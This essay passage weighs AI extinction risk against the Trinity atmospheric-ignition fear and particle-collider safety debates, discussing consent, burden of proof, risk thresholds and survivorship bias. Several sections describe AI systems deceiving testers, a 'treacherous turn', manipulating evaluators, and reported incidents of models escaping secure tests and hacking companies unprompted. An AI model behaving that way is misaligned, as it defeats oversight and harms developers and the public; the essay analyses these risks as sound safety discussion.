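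A majority vote would be better than no vote, but it would not solve the problem. If 60% of people voted to take a 10% chance of extinction, the other 3.2 billion would face it without having agreed, including children, who have the most years to lose. Democracies impose small risks on minorities, such as traffic from a new road, but most people would think it wrong to impose a 10% chance of death this way.

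When people ask what right OpenAI has to release its models, Aaronson asks what right earlier inventors had to release the printing press, electricity and cars. Those inventors caused enormous upheaval without asking anyone. But they didn't think their inventions had a substantial chance of killing everybody, and an inventor who did think so could hardly have used the printing press as a defense. Aaronson also asks by what right anyone could now take the technology away. That question has some force for chatbots that people already use, but much less for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

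Someone with Bostrom's hopes could object that people who die while the world waits haven't consented to the delay either. This is true, and a delay that leads to deaths needs a good reason. But a patient's need for a new drug doesn't entitle her doctor to test it on the neighbours, and people who want to take the risk of building frontier AI would be imposing it on everyone else too.

Investors will be in a better position than the public. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and Nolan notes that they will have to publish a prospectus describing their risks, perhaps including existential ones. A pension fund can decline to buy the shares because of these risks, but its pensioners will still be exposed to any existential risk from the AI.

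Consent matters less as the risk gets smaller. People drive to work without asking their neighbours' permission, although driving puts the neighbours in some danger. If Bethe was right that the air could not burn, the physicists hardly wronged anyone by not asking for consent to that danger. They would have wronged people by not asking if they had believed the risk was 10%, even though nothing happened.

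### Who has to prove what

Häggström also thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. On Buck's account, Compton, by contrast, would have stopped only if someone had proved that the risk was too high.

Häggström puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulation does. Drug companies have to test a medicine before selling it, because they know most about it and profit from the sale. But possibly no AI developer can prove that its system is safe. Tests of an AI's behaviour are informative only if it isn't trying to deceive the testers, and whether it would deceive people is one of the things the testers need to find out. If developers can never prove safety, requiring them to do so amounts to a ban.

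Aaronson warns against standards like that. He argues that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s made it more and more expensive by treating any affordable reactor as insufficiently safe. In his account, countries burned more fossil fuel instead, and the campaigners, who were sure they were saving the world, helped to cause the climate crisis. He concedes that later events could still prove them right. But he argues that stopping a technology can also do great harm, and that people who demand a stop should have to consider that harm.

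Most technologies shouldn't need perfect proof of safety, because people can learn from their failures. If a country builds reactors too freely and has a terrible accident, survivors can investigate it and build better ones. No one could learn from an extinction, so the more likely a first failure is to cause one, the more evidence of safety a developer should have before trying.

In February 2023, Aaronson suggested letting wonder at chatbots outweigh fear until they caused at least some tiny fraction of the harm people accept from cars and power saws. He compared AI to an alien that had landed but had not yet drawn a weapon, and wanted people to hold their fire until they knew more. By September 2026, Nolan reports, models from several developers had broken out of secure tests and hacked real companies without anyone asking them to. This is evidence of the sort Aaronson was waiting for,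 though not proof that a superintelligence would kill anyone. It makes it harder for developers to say that the burden of proof is all on their critics.

### Tiny probabilities and 10%

The usual reply to worries about extinction is that multiplying a minute probability by an enormous loss leads to absurd results. Häggström illustrates this with Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people might one day live on Earth. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean ten billion expected deaths, more than the number of people now alive. Under some of Bostrom's far larger estimates, in which people settle other galaxies, even a 1-in-10³⁰ risk would mean trillions of expected deaths, and by that reasoning nobody could justify crossing a street.

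Something has gone wrong by that point, though philosophers disagree about what. One possible fix is to ignore probabilities below some level, and another is to count each additional life for less once the numbers become huge. Either could affect how much someone worries about a one-in-a-million risk from a collider or an AI model. But one in a million isn't tiny by everyday standards, and safety regulators worry about risks of that size even when only a few people could die.

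At a 10% risk the objection hardly applies, because the argument doesn't depend on multiplying by a huge number. You don't need to think about future galaxies to refuse to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The passengers in Häggström's taxi refuse a 1% risk for the sake of the few people in the car. If anything, the objection applies more to the case for launching. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, launching at a 97% risk is worthwhile only because a 3% chance of an immense gain outweighs the near-certain death of everyone.

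### Two developers

Suppose the head of an AI company believes that her next system has a 10% chance of killing everyone. She can't defend building it by saying that all actions carry some risk, or that critics are multiplying tiny probabilities. She could argue that AI will lower the total risk of extinction, but that works only if the other risks are at least 10%, AI would remove enough of them to outweigh the risk it adds, and waiting would not be safer. She could also argue that AI might let people live much longer, but other people have not agreed to risk their lives for that.

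Her best defence is that a rival would otherwise build something more dangerous. If she believes this, she should be able to explain why her own work doesn't speed the rival up. She should also say publicly what she thinks the risk is, press for an agreement that would let everyone stop, and accept one if it comes. If she resists such an agreement because her company is winning, the rival was not her real reason for building. These obligations also apply to an employee like Hubinger, but less strongly, because he doesn't decide what the company builds and his job is to reduce the danger.

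Another developer may believe the risk is negligible. In his own view he is not gambling with anyone's life, and if he is right, none of the arguments about commercial greed applies to him. But his certainty needs justification, because experts have been badly wrong about the power of what they were building. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, notes that the unexpectedly large Castle Bravo explosion exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

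He also has to account for his colleagues' estimates. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that the people who put the risk at 10% are right, and that otherwise there is no danger. He should then put the risk at one in a thousand, which is more than 300 times Compton's limit and amounts to eight million expected deaths. To get below that limit, he would need to be at least 99.997% sure that they are wrong.

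The physicists could be very sure that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere because they had a calculation that others could check line by line. A developer with an equally good reason to think superintelligence is safe would have a strong incentive to publish it, and worried colleagues would welcome it.

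## Where the comparison fails

The five conclusions people draw from the precedents depend on different parts of the comparison. A difference between AI and the physics can undermine one conclusion, such as the reassurance that earlier fears were groundless, without affecting another, such as the threshold of near-zero risk. Most of the differences make AI look more dangerous than the bomb test or the colliders. The main exception is that AI develops gradually, which may give people time to notice trouble.

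### No theory of what a superintelligence would do

Physicists could settle the question of ignition because Teller proposed a mechanism, as the columnist Mookie Tenembaum stresses in *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender* (Diario Las Américas, 2026). Teller could say which nuclei would react and how, so his colleagues could check the idea on a blackboard. Robert Serber, who attended the July 1942 Berkeley meeting where Teller raised it, said this had taken a few hours. But the fear of AI rests on a chain of steps in which a system becomes more capable and autonomous, deceives the people watching it, gathers resources, escapes and causes a catastrophe. Tenembaum points out that nobody has a number for any of these steps.

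AI Impacts adds that researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk and no theory of intelligence as well founded as nuclear physics. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes today's AI systems as black boxes that produce "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody knew to look for.

*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that there will never be an adequate theory of what a superintelligence would do, because people would have to be as intelligent as the system to know this. That reason is insufficient, since a beginner can predict that a chess champion will beat him without being able to predict her moves. Similarly, if people knew that a superintelligence wanted them to flourish, they might reasonably expect a good outcome without foreseeing how it would happen. The harder problem is finding out what the system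 wants and making sure that this doesn't change. Hunt and Yampolskiy say that it could reprogram itself or persuade people to reprogram it.

Tenembaum thinks the missing mechanism counts against people who warn about AI. In his view, a machine has no more will than a screwdriver, so it can't set out to exterminate anyone. He accepts that a hydraulic press can crush a hand without intent, but he calls that an accident and expects AI's accidents to come from a minor mistaken assumption, as the excess yield at Castle Bravo did. But the usual fear is of a system that pursues a badly chosen goal and that people can't stop, which requires no malice. Calling the result an accident doesn't limit its size. An AI that could copy itself and acquire more computers might keep doing damage, whereas a bomb's explosion is limited by its fuel.

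The lack of a theory mainly weakens the conclusion about method, because a developer can't yet calculate the risk from superintelligence as Konopinski calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere. It also weakens the reassurance, since a calculation ended the fear of ignition. Without a theory, AI is harder to judge but not more dangerous, and neither side has a proof. But a developer who wants to go ahead needs an argument that it is safe, so ignorance is a bigger problem for her than for someone who wants to wait.

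Active SETI, another of AI Impacts' cases, is closer to AI in this respect. It is the practice of sending messages into space in the hope that another civilisation will receive them. Some scientists feared that a hostile civilisation might receive them. They could not calculate the risk, because nobody knows what extraterrestrials want or can do. Supporters replied that an advanced civilisation could probably detect Earth's radio signals anyway. Without a theory to settle the question, conferences in 2010 and 2015 ended without agreement. A committee had drafted a principle in 2007 that a body representing all of humanity should decide whether to transmit, but nobody adopted it, and people were still sending messages in 2017.

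### No natural experiment

The collider physicists could also point to cosmic rays, which had already produced similar collisions many times. Nothing comparable exists for AI. The nearest natural experiment may be the rise of humans. Hunt and Yampolskiy observe that when a much stronger species meets a weaker one, it has generally crushed or subjugated it. But this is weak evidence about AI, because humans evolved through competition for food and territory, whereas AI systems are trained to be useful to people.

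Another candidate is the absence of alien machines. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) lists a hostile race of space-colonising robots among the things that might destroy the Earth, alongside asteroids and exploding stars. If civilisations often built AIs that spread through the galaxy and killed whatever they found, some might have arrived by now. But astronomers could have missed an AI that killed its makers and stayed at home, and we would also expect to see no alien machines if nobody else had ever built a computer. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits on natural disasters do not in general apply to disasters that only a new technology makes possible, such as those caused by engineered microorganisms.

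Collider physicists had trouble with their natural experiment because a strangelet made by cosmic rays on the Moon would be moving faster than one made at RHIC. That mismatch was small compared with the one between a human brain and a superintelligence. Anyone who cites the colliders to reassure people about AI, or to argue for permission to build it, is therefore relying on a safety argument that AI developers don't have. The lack of such an argument makes AI look more dangerous, but it doesn't affect the case for a strict threshold.

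### Comparing a remark, a bound and a belief

Compton's figure of three in a million comes from a reported remark, and Bethe had rejected it by 1976. AI Impacts quotes him as saying that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Bethe was describing the physics of air, so his statement isn't evidence of how sure anyone was in 1942. If Compton's figure meant anything, it was probably the amount of doubt he would accept, which would make it more like a p(doom) than it first appears. The collider figures are mostly upper bounds, and the AI figures are personal credences.

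These numbers also change by different amounts when we allow for the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. The table applies Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments to four figures. It uses the values from their example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is.

| Stated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Change |
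|---|---|---|
| RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet, 2 in 10³⁵ | About 1 in a million | 5 × 10²⁸ times higher |
| Compton's figure, 3 in a million | About 4 in a million | A third higher |
| Hubinger's 10% | 9.99% | Slightly lower |
| Yampolskiy's 99.999999% | 99.9% | Survival becomes 100,000 times likelier |

Allowing for the chance that the underlying argument is wrong greatly raises the strangelet estimate but hardly changes the 10% estimate. Ord and colleagues note that it lowers extremely high estimates, as the last row shows.

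One in a thousand is far too low an estimate of the chance that an argument about superintelligence is wrong. But suppose there is a 90% chance that the reasoning behind Hubinger's 10% is worthless, and that the risk is zero if it is. That still leaves a risk of 1%, more than 3,000 times Compton's limit. Disagreement between experts can also leave a large risk. *ASI existential risk* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as putting the probability of catastrophe at around 20%, while LeCun says it is below 0.01%. Weighting their figures equally gives about 10%.

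This arithmetic doesn't make the 10% a good estimate. Ord and colleagues designed the formula for calculations that don't account for the chance that they are wrong. A forecaster's credence should already include her doubts, so correcting it again would count them twice. A made-up 10% would also change little under the small correction in the table. The formula shows only that a reader needs to be extremely confident that the forecasters are wrong before the risk falls to Compton's level.

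The mismatch between the figures weakens the threshold conclusion where it relies on an exact ratio, such as the claim that Hubinger's estimate is 33,000 times Compton's limit. The general point still holds because the gap is so large. The mismatch doesn't show that AI is safer or more dangerous than anyone thought, but it makes the colliders look less safe than their smallest risk figures suggest.

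### The useful abilities are the dangerous ones

Igniting the atmosphere would have been an unwanted side effect of the bomb, and once the physicists at Los Alamos had ruled it out, they could build the bomb without that risk. AI developers can't separate the benefit from the danger so easily, because the abilities that would make a system commercially valuable, such as planning well, persuading people and finding weaknesses in software, are the same ones it would need to escape control. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* makes a similar point about misuse, since a model that helps to design drugs may also help someone to design a pathogen.

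The contrast with the bomb isn't perfect. Its designers wanted a powerful explosion, and in the 1946 report the margin of safety shrank as the air got hotter, but it never fell below about 1.6, however powerful the bomb. Nobody has found a similar minimum for AI. The colliders are somewhere in between, because physicists wanted high energies and some hoped to make the black holes that the public feared.

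LeCun thinks that ability and safety can improve together. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of experts' arguments about AI risk, he compares AI to the turbojet. Engineers refined its design over decades without starting from a general principle of safety, and a better turbojet is a safer one. He has a point, because few customers would pay for an assistant that ignored their instructions. But an AI system might behave differently when it is being inspected, which an engine doesn't do. An embezzling accountant is a closer comparison, because getting better at accounting also makes him better at hiding the theft.

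If LeCun is wrong, this difference makes AI more dangerous and weakens the case for permitting it. The physicists went ahead when they had reason to think their calculations had ruled out the risk, so their decision is no precedent for accepting a risk that grows with the abilities developers are trying to produce. The difference also makes a strict threshold harder to accept, because the physicists needed only a few calculations to rule out ignition, whereas AI developers might have to give up the most valuable systems to rule out a loss of control.

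### One test and many releases

The Trinity test was over in moments, whereas AI companies keep releasing models. If each release has the same probability p of causing extinction, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At Häggström's 2% risk per release, the chance of survival falls from 50.3% after 34 releases to 49.3% after 35. At Compton's three in a million, it would take about 231,000 releases to bring that chance down to half. To keep the total risk for 35 releases within three in a million, the risk per release could be no more than about one in 12 million.

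A safety argument for one AI model may not apply to the next, which may have abilities its predecessor lacked. The precedents also involved repeated risks. The ignition question came up again with the hydrogen bomb, and Tenembaum reports that in 1951 Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the whole calculation from first principles. The first of these bombs went off in November 1952 without igniting the atmosphere. RHIC's physicists planned for 200 billion collisions and added up the risk from all of them, but one argument could cover them all because the collisions were much alike.

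The calculation for AI assumes that releases are independent, so the outcome of one gives no information about the next. This assumption could be wrong in several ways. The table compares four possibilities, each with either an average risk of about 2% or a first-release risk of 2%.

| Assumption | Chance of surviving 35 releases | Risk of the 36th release |
|---|---|---|
| Each release independently carries a 2% risk | 49% | 2% |
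| Either every release carries a 4% risk or none carries any, with equal odds | 62% | 0.8% |
| There is a 2% chance that the first release kills everyone, and otherwise they are all harmless | 98% | None |
| The risk rises steadily and reaches 4% at the 35th release | 48% | 4.1% |

In the second and third rows, the releases share a cause, so surviving some of them makes surviving the rest more likely. The fourth row gives almost the same chance of survival as the first, but a long safety record is misleading because the next release is the most dangerous so far. This possibility should worry companies most, since they try to make each generation more capable.

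"Release" is also a rough unit, since many new versions barely differ from the last. Misuse comes after release, as Gibbons notes in War on the Rocks, so 35 apparently harmless releases might include one whose harm has not yet appeared.

Yampolskiy extends the worry about repetition to an unlimited future. *Why They Disagree* reports his view that controlling a superintelligence permanently would be like building a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. But a law of physics rules out perpetual motion, and no such law is known for permanent control. Permanent safety doesn't require the risk to be zero, either. If the risk were 2% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never exceed 4%.

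The risk falls like that only if safety research outpaces the growth in AI's abilities. If it doesn't, repetition makes AI much more dangerous than a single test. This weakens the permission argument most, because someone who accepts one gamble hasn't agreed to a long series of them. A risk threshold would also have to cover the whole series.

### Whether smaller accidents give enough warning

LeCun expects the gradual development of AI to make it safer. *Why They Disagree* summarises his argument that superintelligence will not arrive in a single event, because developers will start with systems as smart as a cat and work upwards, adding guardrails as they go. If he is right, they can stop partway and don't need to prove in advance that the final system is safe, which weakens the threshold and warning conclusions. The physicists at Trinity had no such option, since a small fire in the atmosphere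 would not have given them a chance to reconsider. Kent thought that Brookhaven did, and suggested that further theory, perhaps with cautious early experiments to test the new physics, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the risk before the collider ran in full.

Some evidence already exists about the steps that could lead to an AI catastrophe. Nolan reported in 2026 that AI systems had escaped from secure tests and hacked without being asked to. Tenembaum says that every link in the chain from ability to catastrophe is debatable, but these incidents make the early links harder to dispute. An AI system has now escaped its developers' containment and harmed people outside it, so sceptics can no longer say that this happens only in thought experiments.

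The incidents are weaker evidence about the final link. A model that breaks into a company's computers while working on a task may have no goal beyond finishing it, and stealing data is much easier than killing eight billion people who are trying to stay alive. Someone could even find the incidents reassuring, because people noticed them and the world carried on, but the list leaves out any escape that nobody detected.

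Ord and colleagues recommend using small disasters to check estimates of large ones. If a theory predicts how often disasters of each size should happen, researchers can count the small ones and see whether the theory fits. No such theory exists for AI. Nobody knows whether to expect one extinction for every hundred unauthorised hacks, or none. The incidents should therefore raise a person's estimate of the chance that AI systems will act against their developers' wishes, but nobody can calculate a p(doom) from the number of hacks.

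Häggström doubts that a good record would carry over to more powerful systems. He accepts that companies' tests seem to have worked so far, in that no released model had caused a society-wide disaster when he wrote in August 2025. But he thinks this is mostly because the models weren't capable enough to strain the tests. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and nobody can know beforehand which model will be the first for which the tests really matter.

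Testing is itself risky, because the model has to run inside the company before anyone knows what it can do. If it is very good at manipulating people, it might manipulate the testers. Häggström points out that the company would need to establish that the model can't do this before starting the tests meant to determine whether it can.

Bad behaviour is better evidence than good behaviour. An AI capable of deception might behave well until it no longer needed to, a possibility Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", so a year without incidents could mean either that the systems had improved or that they had learned to deceive their developers. Incidents at least give developers something to investigate. Gradual development makes AI safer than a single all-or-nothing test would, but only if the serious warnings come before the catastrophe and companies stop when they see them. Companies can easily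 explain away a warning when a rival is only a few months behind.

### What two false alarms show

Both precedents were false alarms, and the opponents of regulation whom Noonan describes in Mint conclude that the fears about AI are probably false too. But if either alarm had been true, nobody would be here to cite it, which is more a reason to be careful with the comparison than a difference from AI.

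*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model of a past disaster, such as the eruption of an enormous volcano. Let P be the probability that the disaster happens and Q the chance that humans survive it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that humans who look back will find such a disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a disaster had a 50% chance of happening and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it, surviving humans would find it in their past only about 9% of the time, so they would be likely to underestimate the danger. If nobody could survive it, nobody would ever find it in their past, however probable it had been.

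Tegmark and Bostrom applied this idea to the collider reports. They wrote that the Earth's survival doesn't seem to rule out the possibility that vacuum decay destroys a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because we might live in a region that has escaped. They looked for evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as the fact that none of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter. We would probably still be here if one had.

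"Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?" (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the date of the Earth's formation to limit the risk of disasters such as vacuum decay, which nobody could watch from a distance. It argues that if space were often sterilised, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. From this it calculates that such catastrophes happen to a planet at most about once in a billion years, and derives a limit of one in a trillion on the annual risk from accelerators.

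Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* rejects that calculation. If planets face the same danger in every million years after they form, those that formed early and those that formed late are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of how large the danger is. The calculation would work only if the disasters were as likely to prevent planets from forming as to destroy them afterwards, and an asteroid can't hit a planet that hasn't formed. Kent also thought it highly contentious to call a one-in-a-trillion risk of destroying the Earth reassuringly small. The warning about survivors doesn't depend on the numbers he disputes.

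The scope of that warning is disputable. People alive in July 1945 could have said before the Trinity test that they would die if the air ignited, so they seem to have learned something when they survived. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, survival is more likely if bombs can't ignite the air, so it is some evidence that they can't. The reply is that only survivors can reason this way, so the reasoning will reassure everyone who tries it, including those who were merely lucky.

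The dispute affects the figures on repeated releases, because the second row of that table treats surviving 35 releases as evidence that the 36th is safer. Anyone who thinks survival is no evidence of safety can't rely on that row. The hacking incidents avoid this problem because people would be around to count them whether or not AI is likely to kill everyone later. The other planets play a similar role in Tegmark and Bostrom's argument.

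The physicists' reason for dismissing the fear of ignition has nothing to do with computers. The precedents show that intelligent people can worry about a catastrophe that turns out to be impossible, which is a fair reason for modesty. But a predicted catastrophe can also fail to happen because people believe the warning and act on it. Scientists warned in the 1970s that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, and governments prevented the worst of the damage by phasing out most of those chemicals.

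False alarms also do harm. According to a commentary in Project Syndicate, scientists had to spend valuable time refuting the claims about black holes, and fighting lawsuits against the LHC cost millions of dollars. Acting on a false alarm about AI could do far more harm if it delayed useful medicines. This is a reason to investigate the alarm well, but it doesn't make the alarm any less likely to be true. The survivorship argument doesn't change the danger from AI either; it only greatly weakens the reassurance conclusion.

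### The people who assessed the risk

In all three cases the people who assessed the danger had a stake in going ahead. The physicists who studied ignition worked for the bomb project, and the laboratories chose the experts who reviewed the colliders. Kent objected that this left the acceptable level of risk to the personal standards of whichever scientists the managers consulted. Their reports could then look like public relations for a decision already made.

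The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition would have died with everyone else if they had wrongly ruled it out, so they had a strong reason to get the answer right. But wanting to live doesn't prevent wishful thinking. Ord and colleagues describe "expectation bias", the tendency to reach the answer one hopes for, which they say can affect protesters looking for danger as well as advocates looking for safety. It does the most damage when researchers have to choose among several models that are all known to be incomplete, which is more the case for AI than for atmospheric ignition.

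The people involved also have different kinds of interests at stake. In a column published in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan, the *Financial Times* contributing editor Adam Tooze argues that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, not scientists, soldiers or officials. Tenembaum makes the testable prediction that the stated percentages will rise before each round of fundraising and fall afterwards.

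Nobody stood to make a fortune in July 1945 by concluding that the Trinity test wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The nuclear arms race did involve large sums of money, but mostly after Trinity. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of this went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed.

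An AI company's interests could push its public risk estimates up or down. But when the company decides whether its own next model is safe enough, they mostly push it to say yes. This makes AI look more dangerous and weakens both the permission argument and any version of the method conclusion that leaves the calculation to the developer.

Ord and colleagues suggest splitting an assessment between separate teams and having other people repeat the calculations independently. Once the ignition report was public, a physicist with no connection to Los Alamos could have checked its calculations by hand. But an outsider who wants to check a company's claims about a new AI model needs access to the model, and the company decides who gets it.
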